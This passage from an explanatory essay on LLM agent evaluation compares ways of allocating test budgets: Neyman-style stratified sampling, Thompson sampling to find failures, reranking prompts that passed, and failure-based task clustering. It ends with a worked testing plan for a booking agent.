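The square root stands in for Neyman's standard deviation. The added 0.75 keeps a slice from losing nearly all its labels just because the surrogate makes high-confidence predictions there. It also limits how much sampling rates can differ. Since the square root can't exceed 0.5, no slice is sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another, apart from rounding.

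On four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random selection for the same precision, averaging 22.9% fewer. A more detailed comparison on one of them, the exam MMLU-Redux, uses the same slices for all five splits to show how much the choice of split contributes.

| Split | Average squared error, compared with random selection |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
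| Proportional to the square root of slice size | 86.3% |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

Even perfect knowledge of the standard deviations would cut the squared error by only 17%, and the typical error by about 9%. The figures are also noisy, since with a budget of 100 labels the approximate method beat the supposed optimum by five points. These gains are worth having for a developer who pays specialists to grade thousands of answers. They are small because most sensible splits perform about equally well when failures are fairly common and all count the same, which is also why the booking company gained nothing on its failure rate.

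The savings also don't account for running the surrogate, which has to answer every question ten times. All four benchmarks have answers that software can check, and Liu and colleagues leave open-ended answers to later work. An agent that changes bookings would be harder still to test this way, because the surrogate would need its own simulated customer and database for every run.

### Letting results guide the search

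A tester who wants to discover failures can use the results so far to decide where to run each new test. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, do this with Thompson sampling, a 1933 rule for choosing among options whose rewards are unknown. They scored the impact of 70 airline scenarios from τ-bench by hand: 5 for irreversible actions, 4 for changes that involve a payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 for requests that only look something up.

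The rule keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate. At first, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After three failures in four runs, the average of the distribution is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%, and after five passes and no failures it is 1/7, or 14%. Before each test, the tester draws one random value from every scenario's distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest product. Scenarios that fail often and have high impact scores therefore get most of the tests. But an untested scenario has a wide distribution, so its random value will sometimes be high enough for it to be chosen.

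Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also tried a version that learns from features of the task, such as whether it involves a payment or a change of date, to predict each scenario's failure rate from the results on the others. It then gives the prediction the same weight as two extra runs.

The comparison replayed 824 recorded runs by GPT-4o, 6 to 17 per scenario, instead of running new tests for each rule. It was repeated 30 times in different random orders. The score is the total impact of the failures found, as a percentage of what an oracle with access to every result in advance could find.

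| Rule | 50 tests | 100 tests | 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (every scenario in turn) | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% |
| Highest impact × failure rate so far | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% |
| Thompson sampling with task features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% |

Most of the increase from 25% to 86% can be achieved without Thompson sampling. Nine times in ten, the third rule multiplies the impact score by the failure rate so far and picks the highest product. Otherwise it chooses at random. It reached 82% with 50 tests and was slightly ahead of Thompson sampling with 100, though that lead could be due to chance. Thompson sampling had a clear advantage with 300 tests.

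The score also counts every repeat failure of the same scenario, which suits a search for the most failures but not for the most kinds of failure. The published costs imply that the best rule found about 44 failures in its 50 tests, with an average impact of 4.9, while uniform testing found about 22, with an average impact of 2.9. But uniform testing ran 50 different scenarios once each, so its 22 failures came from 22 different scenarios. Many of the best rule's 44 must have been repeats, since only 46 of the 70 scenarios ever failed and many of those had low impact scores. The paper doesn't report how many different scenarios they came from. A list of 22 failing scenarios might be more useful to an engineer than repeated failures of the same few. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones.

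A company could fix this by counting only the first failure of each scenario and passing the case to its engineers. Nobody has yet shown how large the advantage would be under that scoring.

These failures weren't rare either. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, failed about 42% of the recorded runs, so a few tests were enough to tell bad scenarios from good ones. If every scenario failed once in 1,000 runs, almost all of 50 tests would pass, and the rule would divide tests mostly by impact score. Those scores treat an irreversible mistake as only five times as bad as a failed lookup. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a wrong score could move tests away from scenarios that matter, and that a scenario with few tests hasn't been shown to be safe.

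### Returning to prompts that passed

When failures are less common, a tester can start with a few runs of every prompt and then rerun some of the prompts that passed. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tried this with the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench and two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They collected 5 answers to each prompt, and then 150 more in a separate run to see which failures the first round had missed.

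| | Qwen, 5 answers | Qwen, 150 answers | Gemma, 5 answers | Gemma, 150 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that failed | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

Collecting thirty times as many answers barely changed the estimated failure rates, but it doubled the number of prompts on which Qwen was known to fail and more than tripled the number for Gemma. A developer who wanted only to estimate the failure rate could have stopped after five answers.

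Of the 4,923 prompts Qwen had passed five times out of five, 790 failed at least once in the longer run. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict these hidden failures from the wording of the prompts and the results of the first round. The 10% of prompts it ranked as most risky contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with about 10% for a random selection of the same size.

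A simpler ranking was nearly as good. It scores each prompt by its average similarity to the five most similar prompts that have already failed. Its top 10% contained about 24% of Qwen's hidden failures and 17% of Gemma's. Testers can apply the same principle without training anything, by next checking requests that resemble known failures. But at least three-quarters of the hidden failures were outside the top 10%, so a low rank doesn't prove that a prompt is safe.

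The 10% budget also leaves out the first round. With Qwen, the two rounds together would take about 102,000 answers (28,470 in the first and about 74,000 in the second). They would expose 972 failing prompts, 771 in the first round and 201 in the second. Spreading the same number of answers evenly would give each prompt about 18. If each doubling of the number of answers exposes about the same number of new failing prompts, which is only a guess from the two totals, an even spread would expose about 1,070. The ranking may well be useful, but 150 answers per prompt is probably too many, and it might be better to give more of the high-ranked prompts 20 or 30 answers each. Broadwater and Broadwater don't claim to have found the best split.

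The judge is also a concern because it agreed with a person on only 80% of 200 sampled answers. If it wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, a prompt that never failed would have a 14% chance of at least one flag in 150 answers. Some of Qwen's hidden failures are therefore probably false alarms, and the program may partly have learned which prompts the judge misgrades. But false alarms probably don't explain most of the hidden failures, since the same judge found them in only 3.8% of Gemma's remaining prompts, compared with 16% of Qwen's.

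### Finding the weakest slices

A developer may also want to know where a model is weakest, so that engineers can start there. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, groups benchmark tasks by which models fail them, even if the tasks look unrelated. He obtained 25 groups from 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed. For each of 18 models, he built the groups from the other 17 and tested how well a small sample would rank the groups from the model's weakest to its strongest. He scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct order and 0 for an order unrelated to it.

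With 50 tasks spread across the groups, the score was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for random tasks and 0.64 for tasks spread across the original benchmarks. With 100 tasks, the score was 0.74, slightly below the 0.76 for the original benchmarks. Rankings don't usually get worse with twice as much data, and the uncertainty ranges are wide, so the 0.81 may be partly luck.

Saban also compared two ways of dividing the tasks among the groups. One guarantees each group at least three tasks and divides the rest according to group size. The other gives every group the same number. For this comparison he built the groups from all 18 models, which makes the problem easier.

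| Tasks | Minimum, then by size | Equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 250 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The first two rows are hard to believe. Three tasks in each of 25 groups would take 75 tasks, so the guarantee can't hold for budgets of 10, 25 or 50. Ten tasks also can't rank 25 groups. The score probably covers only the groups that received enough tasks, which would also explain the zeros for the equal split. From 100 tasks on, the results make sense, and the equal split is slightly better, as expected, because small and large groups count equally in the ranking.

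### Dividing the company's 1,000 tests

The booking company could reasonably reserve part of its testing budget for random sampling, set a minimum for each slice, and divide the rest according to severity.

| | Lookups | Changes | Cancellations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reserve (expected numbers) | 180 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Minimum per slice | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Share weighted by severity | 124 | 193 | 303 | 620 |
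| Total | 364 | 273 | 363 | 1,000 |

The reserve is a random sample of recent requests, meant to catch kinds of request that nobody listed. A sample of 200 has at least a 95% chance of including any given kind that makes up 1.5% or more of use. If a sampled request fits a known slice, the company can add it to that slice's results. The size of the reserve is a matter of judgement. A reserve of 200 will almost certainly miss the dead-relative requests. To find those, the company could search its records for unfamiliar requests, which doesn't require running the agent.

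The minimum is 60 because that is just enough tests to rule out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence. A company that wants to rule out a 1% failure rate would need about 300. The minimum also limits how many slices a company can have. Thirty slices with 60 tests each would take 1,800 tests, so a company with a smaller budget would have to merge some slices or run fewer tests on the harmless ones.

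The remaining 620 tests follow Neyman's formula for harm. The formula is a theorem, but the severity figures it uses are the company's opinion. The whole plan has a standard error of about 14,900 units of monthly harm. That is only 6% more than the ideal split, because of the reserve and the minimum, and the plan measures the failure rate better than that split does.

The company can also set aside some tests for a guided search. Giving 100 of the 620 tests to experts or an automated attacker would raise the error only to about 15,900 units. No study shows how many tests a developer should move from estimation to discovery, so the 100 is also a judgement. Limited evidence supports three sensible ways to use these tests: starting with high-impact requests, trying requests that resemble known failures, and not repeating a case once it has failed. The company should keep the results out of its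 estimates unless it knows how to reweight them.

Even this plan can't show that cancellations are safe. If all 363 passed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.8% by the rule of three, or eight wrongful cancellations a month, so the company would need to keep delaying cancellations by a day. When it tests the next version of the agent, it can replace its guesses with the failure rates it measured. It should keep the minimum even for slices that had no failures, because an update can break something that used to work.
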